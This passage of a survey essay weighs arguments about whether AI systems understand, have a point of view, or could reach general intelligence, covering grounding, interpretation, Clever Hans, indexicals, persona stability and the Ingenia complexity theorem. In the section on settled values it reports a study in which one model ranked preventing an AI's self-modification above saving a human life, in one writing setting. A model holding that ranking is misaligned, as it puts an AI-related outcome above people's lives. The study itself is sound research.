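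Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire but wasn't selected for doing so, so it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. Evolution kept some brain cells because they respond to edges in what a person sees, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

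Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who have dealt with the world wrote the text they learn from. Most people know about enriched uranium second-hand too. The second condition is harder to meet, since training to predict the next word rewards matching the text, whether or not it is true. But developers usually train a model further. In the simplest case, people choose the more accurate of two answers, and software adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. This training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. On this account, a model that often makes things up can still have grounded states, just as a nervous animal that flees from rustling leaves can still represent predators.

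One weakness is that the people who compare answers judge them by what seems true. If they reward a confident mistake, training favours whatever convinces them, and it is unclear whether the model's resulting states represent the world or the judges' opinions. This problem is smaller where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program the model has written.

In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position on the board and affect the next move they predict. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A language model that only passes commands to a robot gains no grounding from it. But newer systems learn from images,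 movements and their results together, so training can favour internal states that help the robot succeed.

One reader objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If such a controller meets the two conditions, they are easy to satisfy. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they claim only that models' internal states can represent things, not that the models understand anything.

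Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They describe two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them. Alternatively, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's route is sound for a given question *h* when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that every claim in the model's answer is also one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test by adding a policy that was not in the airline's documents. So did a customer-service chatbot that correctly answered a question about programming, because its designated sources covered only customer service. The test measures agreement with the chosen sources, which is useful, but it does not measure grounding.

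Their argument about grounding depends on another part of the diagram, an arrow from people to the world that stands for experience. The model has no such arrow. It learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which in their view is different from learning that it is. They see the model's success as parasitic on writers who have seen, touched and argued about things. They apply the same argument to cameras and robots, which they say also supply only data that represents the world.

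This describes well where a text-trained model gets its information, but the missing arrow is an assumption, not a mathematical result. If sensor data never counts as contact with the world, it is unclear why the signals in a person's optic nerve should. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world, while machines only process representations of it. Their case against robots therefore depends on what experience is and whether a machine could have a first-person perspective.

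### When more than one reading is sound

Humanities scholars who study hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, have a different complaint. Many of the texts they interpret have no single correct reading. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Computational Hermeneutics*. They say that generative AI systems, which they call "context machines", do interpret, though not as people do. They object mainly to how researchers test these systems.

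They name three features of interpretation that tests tend to overlook:

- Situatedness: meaning depends on when, where and by whom something is made or read. *Huckleberry Finn* is a different experience for a reader today than it was for an American in the 1880s.
- Plurality: several readings can be sound, because communities have different ways of making sense of things. What one group calls bias may be another group's values.
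- Ambiguity: a reader should sometimes keep conflicting readings open. Choosing between two senses of "light" helps a translator, but may ruin a poem that needs both.

Traditional scholars describe reading as a circle in which a reader uses a line to understand the poem, then uses the poem to reinterpret the line. Kommers and colleagues find a version of this in a transformer's attention operation, which repeatedly updates the representation of each word based on the others. The comparison fits the movement between part and whole, but a reader can also decide that their first interpretation was unfair to the poet, and the description of attention does not account for that judgment.

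A small calculation shows how an ordinary benchmark can discourage ambiguity. Suppose that 60% of people hear "It's cold in here" as a request and 40% as a complaint. A model that always answers "request" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that gives the two readings in the same proportions as people do agrees with that person only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. The second model reflects the range of human readings better but gets a lower score. Test designers can also remove the disagreement beforehand, as Li and colleagues did when they left errands that divided their raters out of CORE-100. That makes sense for a trip to the car wash, but the same rule would exclude many good poems.

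Kommers and colleagues ask for three changes to benchmarks. Tests should run over several exchanges, since a single answer shows little about how a system revises its reading. They should include people, because interpretation often develops in conversation with a machine. They should also examine the cultural setting and assess why a response is appropriate there, as well as whether it is correct. Some researchers already do parts of this. One benchmark compares the social norms that Chinese and American viewers apply to AI-generated videos, and another study found that some of the human-like behaviour of chatbots appears only after several turns.

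The proposal is less clear about how to recognise a bad reading. Several readings of the dinner guest's remark may be sound, but reading it as an order for soup is not. Kommers and colleagues say that a reading must be legitimate within its own context, which leaves test designers to decide who judges legitimacy. This makes a single score for "general" interpretation hard to defend, but it does not show that machines interpret badly.

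Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed in *Science* in 2025 that people should stop treating large models as minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, but nobody asks whether the price understands that information. Better questions about such a technology are what it preserves, what it distorts and who benefits.

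This view explains why a model can contain so much human knowledge without having a life of its own. But being a cultural technology does not by itself rule out being a mind, and people also depend on culture for much of what they can do. In Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell attributes people's generality more to their social surroundings than to their individual intelligence.

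In 2024 the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald raised a further difficulty. Unlike a photocopier, a language model can invent a name for something new and go on using it. The word's history in human writing cannot explain what the new name refers to. The model's beliefs and intentions could explain it, if it has any. According to one school of philosophy, a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

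### What the observer contributes

Alan Turing thought a judgment of intelligence depends partly on the person who makes it. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he described intelligence as an "emotional concept". An observer who senses a plan behind a machine's behavior but cannot predict it is inclined to call the machine intelligent, while someone who has worked out its rules may not. Turing had tried a version of this with chess, in which a person following written rules by hand acted as the machine. He expected a weak player to find it hard to tell this opponent from another weak player.

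His better-known imitation game followed in 1950. Researchers largely stopped using it as a formal test years ago. But according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), Umang Bhatt and co-authors argue in a 2026 *Science* article that its ideal of human likeness still influences discussions of AGI.

Dennett drew a different lesson from the observer's role. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could calculate what every circuit will do or study the program. It is usually quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The observer chooses whether to use the strategy, but its success does not depend on that choice. The strategy also works for a thermostat, if the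 observer assumes it wants the room at 20 degrees, but adds little because the mechanism is so simple.

On Dennett's view, whether a chatbot understands depends partly on how well the intentional stance predicts its behavior and where those predictions fail. Someone who assumes that a chatbot wants to help and that it knows how car washes work will predict that it recommends driving to the car wash. In early 2026, that prediction was wrong for most chatbots. Such predictions are right for many ordinary requests, so the intentional stance works for these systems, but it fails in some cases where it would seldom fail for a person.

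The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so good behaviour is never enough to make a system intelligent. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could fit in an hour. A machine stores them all, finds one that begins like the current conversation, and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, and we could predict it perfectly by taking the intentional stance, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

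Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The example still works as an argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, since a definition should hold even in impossible cases. But it doesn't describe language models. A model with 100 billion 16-bit values stores 1.6 × 10¹² bits, far too few to list all those conversations. To respond well to so many, it has to use patterns that they share. Block's argument doesn't show whether those are the right patterns, so researchers have to find out how a model reaches its answers.

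### The horse that could not count

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and naming composers, all by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected a trick, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official study declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst tried to suppress these changes in his own face but could not fully do so.

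Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk she gave in December 2025. It sets out six principles that she takes from research on babies and animals, and which Mitchell published in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design control experiments to test other explanations.
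3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Investigate how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate what a system is able to do from what it manages to show on a particular test.
6. Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

Tests that score only a model's answers carry a familiar risk of overestimating its abilities. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and other models puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers. When their final grid was correct, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their rules involved the sizes of the numbers that stood for colours, which are irrelevant to the puzzle.

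When the models were given the same puzzles as images, their low scores could instead understate their grasp of the rules. They sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the dimensions of the grid. Psychologists had met the same problem with babies. Jean Piaget noticed that young infants do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers think that the infants do know, but forget or cannot yet coordinate the search.

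A good control can take years to find. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that infants chose the puppet from whichever scenes included the bouncing. The first group's lead author disputed this in 2015, and a 2024 repeat of the study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeated studies as lacking novelty. The paired errands in CORE-100 are a control like the 2012 bouncing test.

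Experiments like these can distinguish between two explanations only if the explanations predict different behaviour in some situation. They can therefore test the claim that a model succeeds by a shortcut, but not Searle's claim, since Searle grants that the program could behave perfectly in every test. They can also reveal an ability that nobody was testing for. Hans could not add, but he read human faces so well that it took a psychologist and a series of experiments to discover what he was doing.

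## What is a point of view, and do AI systems lack one?

Critics who say that a machine has no point of view may be denying any of three things. A locating point of view lets an agent act on "I", "here" and "now". An agent has an experiential point of view if there is something it is like to be that agent, and an evaluative one if things matter to it in a settled way. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could not add, had a point of view in all three senses. He stood in a particular place, it presumably felt like something to be him, and he wanted carrots. Scholars of interpretation hold that every reading comes from some standpoint, but a reader could have a standpoint in one of these senses and lack it in another.

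### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail led up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and it grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

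Perry had been right all along that someone was making a mess. A helpful person with that belief would look for the culprit, but would check their own cart on realizing "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a name or a description doesn't have the same effect. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. He might even have seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself, said truly "He is making a mess", and walked faster to catch the man he saw.

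"Now" works the same way. A professor can know all morning that a meeting starts at noon and still be sitting in the office at noon, because they have not realised that it starts now. Perry concluded that what people believe differs from the state they are in when they believe it. Another shopper could have believed the same thing about the same man but, being in a different state, would have tapped him on the shoulder.

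David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, they must lack another kind of knowledge.

Lewis described this kind of knowledge in terms of possible worlds. On the usual view, learning a fact means ruling out the worlds in which it is false. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each with two such gods, so a god could at first occupy any of four positions. Learning every fact rules out one world and leaves two positions. To rule out one of those, the god has to learn something about himself, namely which god he is. Lewis therefore proposed that to believe something is always to ascribe a property to oneself.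 To believe that a glue dissolves in acetone, for example, is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

### Does an agent need an "I"?

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) deny that action requires first-person thoughts. In their example, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table. So François ducks. Their opponents think this explanation is incomplete without the belief "I am François". Cappelen and Dever answer that François's body makes that belief unnecessary. He may have many intentions about many people, but only those that match something his body can do lead directly to action.

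Cappelen and Dever treat the two gods as a version of a puzzle the logician Gottlob Frege raised about names. Someone can know that the evening star is bright without knowing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. If people can fail to connect two ways of thinking about a planet, it is no surprise that they can fail to connect two ways of thinking about themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the fact that "John Perry" cannot replace "I" in the supermarket story. *The Inessential Indexical*, a review of their earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that deliberation is harder to explain this way. Someone who decides to play tennis intends to play it themselves, and it would be odd to intend somebody else's action.

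Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot called Robbie. Robbie has a map of the world centred on the middle of the Earth, on which he is just one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, his program finds the book nearest to R and runs the motors that bring R closer to it. They conclude that Robbie can move the book without ever knowing which object he is.

But suppose that engineers build an identical robot, label it "S", and copy Robbie's program into it unchanged. The program will find the book nearest to R, work out how R should move, and move the second robot that way instead. The engineers have to change the label in the program to "S". This connects one object on the map with the motors that the program controls, and the connection does for the robot what "I" did for Perry. Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that a connection is not a belief, and Perry could agree. In Perry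 (2022), *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, he complains that critics misread him as requiring a word for "I" inside the head. A drinker who sees a full mug within reach already has information about the drinker, and can pick the mug up without any such word.

Whatever philosophers call it, engineers know how to build it. Lewis borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of himself without discovering where or who he is. Lingens can work it out only by combining what he reads with what he sees around him. Robots find themselves on a map by the same combination. Suppose a robot has a perfect map of a circular corridor with ten positions, and there are doors at positions 1, 2 and 5. Its sensor reports a door 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there is not. If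 it starts with no idea where it is and the sensor reports a door, the probability of each of the three door positions becomes

0.9 / (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 26%.

The robot then rolls forward one position and the sensor reports a door again. The probability that it is at position 2 rises to 66%, because that is the only door directly after another door. The robot has learned more about where it is in the corridor, while its map of the corridor has stayed the same.

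Language models have more trouble with "now". Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years with his old beliefs and so thinks he is still a young man. A model whose training text ended last year can make a similar mistake about the date, but including today's date in its input usually corrects it.

An agent also has to keep track of what it has done. Software normally labels the parts of the record that the model wrote. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested what happens without labels, using the chat model Llama 3.1 70B. When asked whether it had written a one-sentence summary, the model gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. G. also had the model write summaries as a pirate and as a librarian, then showed them to the model in its ordinary role. It gave a probability of only 5% for the pirate's summaries,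 but 89% for the librarian's. The model seems to recognise the style of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than everything it has written. This is like Perry failing to recognise the man in the mirror, and a label would fix it.

### What is it like to be a bat?

None of this requires the robot in the corridor to feel anything. Thomas Nagel wrote the classic account of an experiential point of view in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* He argued that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. Bats find their way by listening to echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching moths by mouth, but Nagel wanted to know what a bat's life is like for the bat, not what it would be like for a person.

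Nagel argues that science makes progress by moving away from any particular point of view. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, perhaps better than people do, because lightning is more than the way it looks to people. But the look of lightning exists only for creatures that see, so a description that leaves out their point of view also leaves out the look. Nagel thought that nobody yet understood how the mind could be the brain, but he did not conclude that it is something else.

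Nagel's argument gives no basis for predicting what machines will fail to do. He allowed that a robot might behave like a person and experience nothing, and he used this possibility to show that a theory of behaviour is not a theory of experience. A critic who thinks that a lack of experience would limit a machine's abilities would also have to claim that experience does something for people that nothing else could do for a machine.

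People with blindsight provide some evidence about what conscious sight does. After damage to the visual part of the brain, they report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can often guess correctly whether something is moving there. They seldom use this information unless someone asks them to guess, so conscious sight may help people act on what is in front of them without prompting. But the damage removes much visual processing along with the experience, so it is hard to tell which loss explains why they need prompting. A robot might also act on what its camera detects without conscious sight, since a programmer can pass that information straight to its planning software.

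A few tasks do require subjective experience. Someone who tests a mattress and calls it comfortable is reporting how it feels. A machine with pressure sensors might predict people's opinions of the mattress better than any human tester, but if it feels nothing, it cannot give a first-hand opinion. Apart from such reports, a lack of experience seems to affect what kind of thing a system is without limiting what it can do.

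### Characters without an author

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. A model learns from text that contains many characters, and it continues a conversation in the voice of one that fits. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a fair player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks for the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, as long as it fits the answers already given. An actor who plays Macbeth has their own opinions about murder, but Shanahan and colleagues saw the chatbot as a network that could produce other characters just as easily, with no such actor behind it.

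This described the models of the time fairly well, but developers now put a great deal of work into a single character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a newer theory, the persona selection model, in which further training leaves the other characters in place but makes the helpful assistant much more likely. Researchers can undo some of this. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the internal values of Llama 3.3 70B to push it away from the assistant. When asked during a role play whether it was a large language model, the unaltered model answered that it was both a language model and an engineer, while the altered model denied being a language model.

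Drugs and brain injuries can change people's characters, so the fact that this treatment can change a model's character doesn't show that the model lacks a standpoint. A more informative test is to change only the model's circumstances and see what happens to its values.

### How settled are a model's values?

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in one region or another, receiving money, or preventing an AI's shutdown. They gave each model the same choices as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. This did not surprise Trhlik and colleagues, because earlier research had found that different models agree in ranking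 saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt.

Finer judgments were much less stable. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of the settings. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates. If a model values one outcome five times as much as another in a news article but twice as much in a Reddit post, its exchange rate has changed by a factor of 2.5. The typical factor across the five settings was 2.47, though some of this is chance, because the factor compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or answering a bare question.

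This makes it harder to say what a model values regardless of context. But a person might also defend one position in a school essay and another in a video, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. The bare question was no more neutral than the rest, and it produced some of the most unusual rankings.

Role play is a harder test, because the model must adopt somebody else's values. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 40 stories, stopped each one a little over halfway through, and had six models play the characters from there. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In the most common ending, the characters kept their goals, avoided doing anything irreversible, and waited. When interviewed during the stories, the characters still knew who they were and what they wanted.

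At 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice, Zhang and colleagues removed the character's personality from the prompt, kept the facts, and looked at what the model did. In three cases out of four, the model made a choice the character might have made. In about one in six, the model held back where the character would have pressed on. The same software simulated the world in every replay, so it may have contributed to the dull endings, but it cannot explain the difference between choices made at the same moment with and without a personality.

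So something persists beneath the characters, contrary to the simplest version of the role-play theory. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) provides further evidence of this. Few simulated people changed their values over a long series of conversations (1.9% with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B), but with every model the changes tended towards putting security first. It is less clear whether a tendency to caution amounts to a value, since someone can be consistently cautious without holding any view about what matters.

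A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence than its choices. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied a very long programming session at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language was their favourite. A model might say it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but choose Python after the real session. Seventeen of the models gave noticeably less assistant-like answers after the real session. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, and one short reminder of the assistant's role usually reversed it, so the session seems to have changed the models' manner of speaking rather than given them a personality. Either answer is weak evidence about whether a model has a favourite language.

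Lasting memory could in principle give an agent a more settled standpoint by carrying something from one conversation to the next, but at present it mostly carries facts about the user. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes about user traits such as impatience or thrift, then gave agents tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. In all eight models, the notes led agents to choose worse settings for their tools, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. An employee would make a similar mistake by buying the cheapest fire extinguisher because the boss dislikes waste. Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios to provoke this mistake, so it is presumably rarer in ordinary use. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related effect on models' reasoning about questions without checkable answers. Memory of this kind makes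 an agent's judgment depend more on its user, which is nearly the opposite of giving it its own standpoint.

Current models therefore have settled priorities on large matters but not on small ones. Even completely settled priorities would not be enough for an evaluative point of view. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a fixed target, but it would have a point of view only if the temperature also mattered to it. Tests of consistency cannot establish whether anything matters to a system.

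### People who do not want to perform tasks

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu thinks definitions of AGI leave out this mattering from the start. In The Hinternet, he returns to an earlier argument that AGI is impossible. The argument assumed that an AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task a person can, and no machine could already know, for example, a private version of a language that two people speak only in their bedroom. He now accepts that defenders of AGI mean a machine that could learn such things, and that this changes the argument.

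Smith-Ruiu still makes the larger objection that people mostly don't want to perform intellectual tasks. They want to make a name for themselves, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. One of his examples is Aaryan Shukla, a boy who was full of nerves and joy when he won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed. Describing what Shukla did as addition leaves out most of what was going on. Smith-Ruiu suspects that task-based definitions appeal to the technology industry because they make office work look like the whole of human life and leave out people such as a healer in the mountains of Madagascar.

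This is a fair complaint against treating such definitions as descriptions of people, but it does not show that a machine would do the tasks badly. A pocket calculator adds faster than Shukla without feeling nervous. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing, because a machine that can do anything on request still depends on people to want something.

### Which point of view does each critic need?

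A robot that finds its way down a corridor refutes the claim that a machine cannot act on "I", "here" and "now", because that claim uses only the locating sense of "point of view". Floridi and colleagues deny that cameras and robots put a machine in touch with the world, so their argument depends on the experiential sense. They would also have to show that intelligence requires experience. Nagel does not support that step, because he allowed for a robot that behaves like a person and feels nothing.

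The arguments of Haugeland and of Jaeger and colleagues depend on the evaluative sense of "point of view". Lacking a point of view in this sense might show that a machine's judgments are not its own, but not that they are bad. To show that they are bad, a critic needs a testable prediction, such as Dreyfus's that networks without human concerns would generalise in the wrong way. Smith-Ruiu's argument also depends on the evaluative sense, but his conclusion is mainly about people. Even if he is right about why Shukla adds, a machine could still do all the same addition.

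## Is there a proof that machine general intelligence is out of reach?

A machine might do everything people do even if nothing matters to it, so critics who think AGI is out of reach need to argue that machines can't match human performance. The failures of current systems can't show this, so some critics argue from mathematics or logic. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal attempt in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to have proved that nobody could create human-like intelligence by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

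### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia's records of human behaviour contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so some program does behave like a person. Ingenia only has to find that program, or one that behaves roughly the same way.

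In the formal version, each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, which fixes how likely each pair is. From these samples Ingenia must find a program *A*, at most *K* bits long, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

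The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in each situation, and the margin is 1/*n*. For situations of 1,000 bits, a program would pass if it chose a human-like behaviour 1.1% of the time, compared with 1% for random choice. Ingenia's method needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

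According to the Ingenia theorem, no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If a method takes *n*² steps, doubling *n* quadruples the running time, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra bit doubles it.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and a limit on program size. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one does: either an efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara (2022) had proved that this is hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

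Suppose that Ingenia had a tractable method for learning human behaviour. Anyone could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, the first case would hold; otherwise, the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

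Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to expose them every time. They dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and close, but do not say that it is impossible in principle.

### Hard in general, easy in practice

Computer scientists usually call a problem hard because of its worst cases. One such problem involves a row of switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in the named position, and the problem is to find whether any setting satisfies every rule. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, notes that many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form. A proposed setting is easy to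 check, but ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms.

This problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-hard, which means a tractable method for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a tractable method that always works, but many lists of rules are easy to solve. If each rule names only two switches, a computer can quickly follow the consequences of a choice to the end. For example, under the rule "A up or B down", putting A down forces B down, which may force C. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* similarly notes that an obvious pattern can make a jigsaw easy.

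*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can classify a set of examples perfectly. Developers can still train networks with billions of adjustable values because they don't need a perfect fit to the hardest possible sets of examples.

### Whose behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of *D* changes during the argument. In the description of Ingenia's task, *D* is what people do, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The proof therefore shows that every learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is such a distribution.

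Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that computers cannot learn to label photographs in the ImageNet collection, although they have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above the midpoint. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so anyone can replace "human behaviour" with a task that computers already do.

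Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little, since a program can easily produce endless gibberish that no person would write. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learning method can start with assumptions that suit that structure, as the no-free-lunch results require. A child also learns human behaviour partly from examples, without a method that would work on every distribution.

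Pointing to human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict would not repair the proof. People can encrypt messages with a secret random key, for instance, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result. But other people couldn't predict it either, so the machine's failure would not show that it lacked human intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable.

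Any proof of this kind also faces the difficulty that NP-hardness applies to problems with infinitely many cases, and human behaviour is one case. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like program exists, so a "method" that ignored the data and simply printed that program would immediately solve Ingenia's problem for human behaviour. Nobody knows what to print, but NP-hardness doesn't measure that kind of ignorance.

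*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result about claims that a machine *does* have general intelligence. If such a claim has to hold for every possible mixture of tasks, the machine's guaranteed average is only its score on its worst task. A machine that scored 5 on juggling and 95 on everything else would have a guaranteed average of 5. Both optimists and sceptics need to state which situations they mean.

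Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their broader position. In a later paper, they warn psychologists against using AI models in place of human thought, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also depends on an unproved conjecture. Hirahara showed that a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance would yield a tractable method, using random choices, for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The Ingenia theorem therefore assumes that some of these problems have no tractable method, even with random choices. This assumption is at least as strong as the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which concerns methods without random choices. Most computer scientists believe both, but P versus NP remains open. If P equals NP, the theorem gives no reason to think that Ingenia's task is hard.

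In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis as a claim about worst cases. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows like 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of switches. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the refutation. According to 许, Ryan Williams of MIT led the work of explaining the proof and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable.

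This refutation does not affect the Ingenia theorem, because Hirahara's result does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) time, according to Aaronson (2026). This grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) but faster than any fixed power of *n*, so 3-SAT still has no known tractable method. The algorithm also has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, which no computer could store. Some other results about learning did assume the hypothesis and have lost their support, including those in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026).

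The size limit *K* is a bigger problem for the theorem. In Hirahara's hard cases, the labels fit a simple kind of rule, which checks whether certain positions in the string contain an odd number of 1s. School algebra, done systematically, finds such a rule quickly. Deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit is hard. But the rule needs only about one bit per position, to mark whether that position counts. So in these cases, learning is hard only if the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation.

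Real developers don't face this limit, since their models are far larger than any prompt. Hirahara notes that nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard without a size limit. The assumptions behind modern cryptography do imply that learning is hard without one, because a good cipher's output looks random to anyone who lacks the key. A theorem based on those assumptions would suit large models better, but it would also concern arbitrary distributions, so Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

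### Matching a system without modelling it

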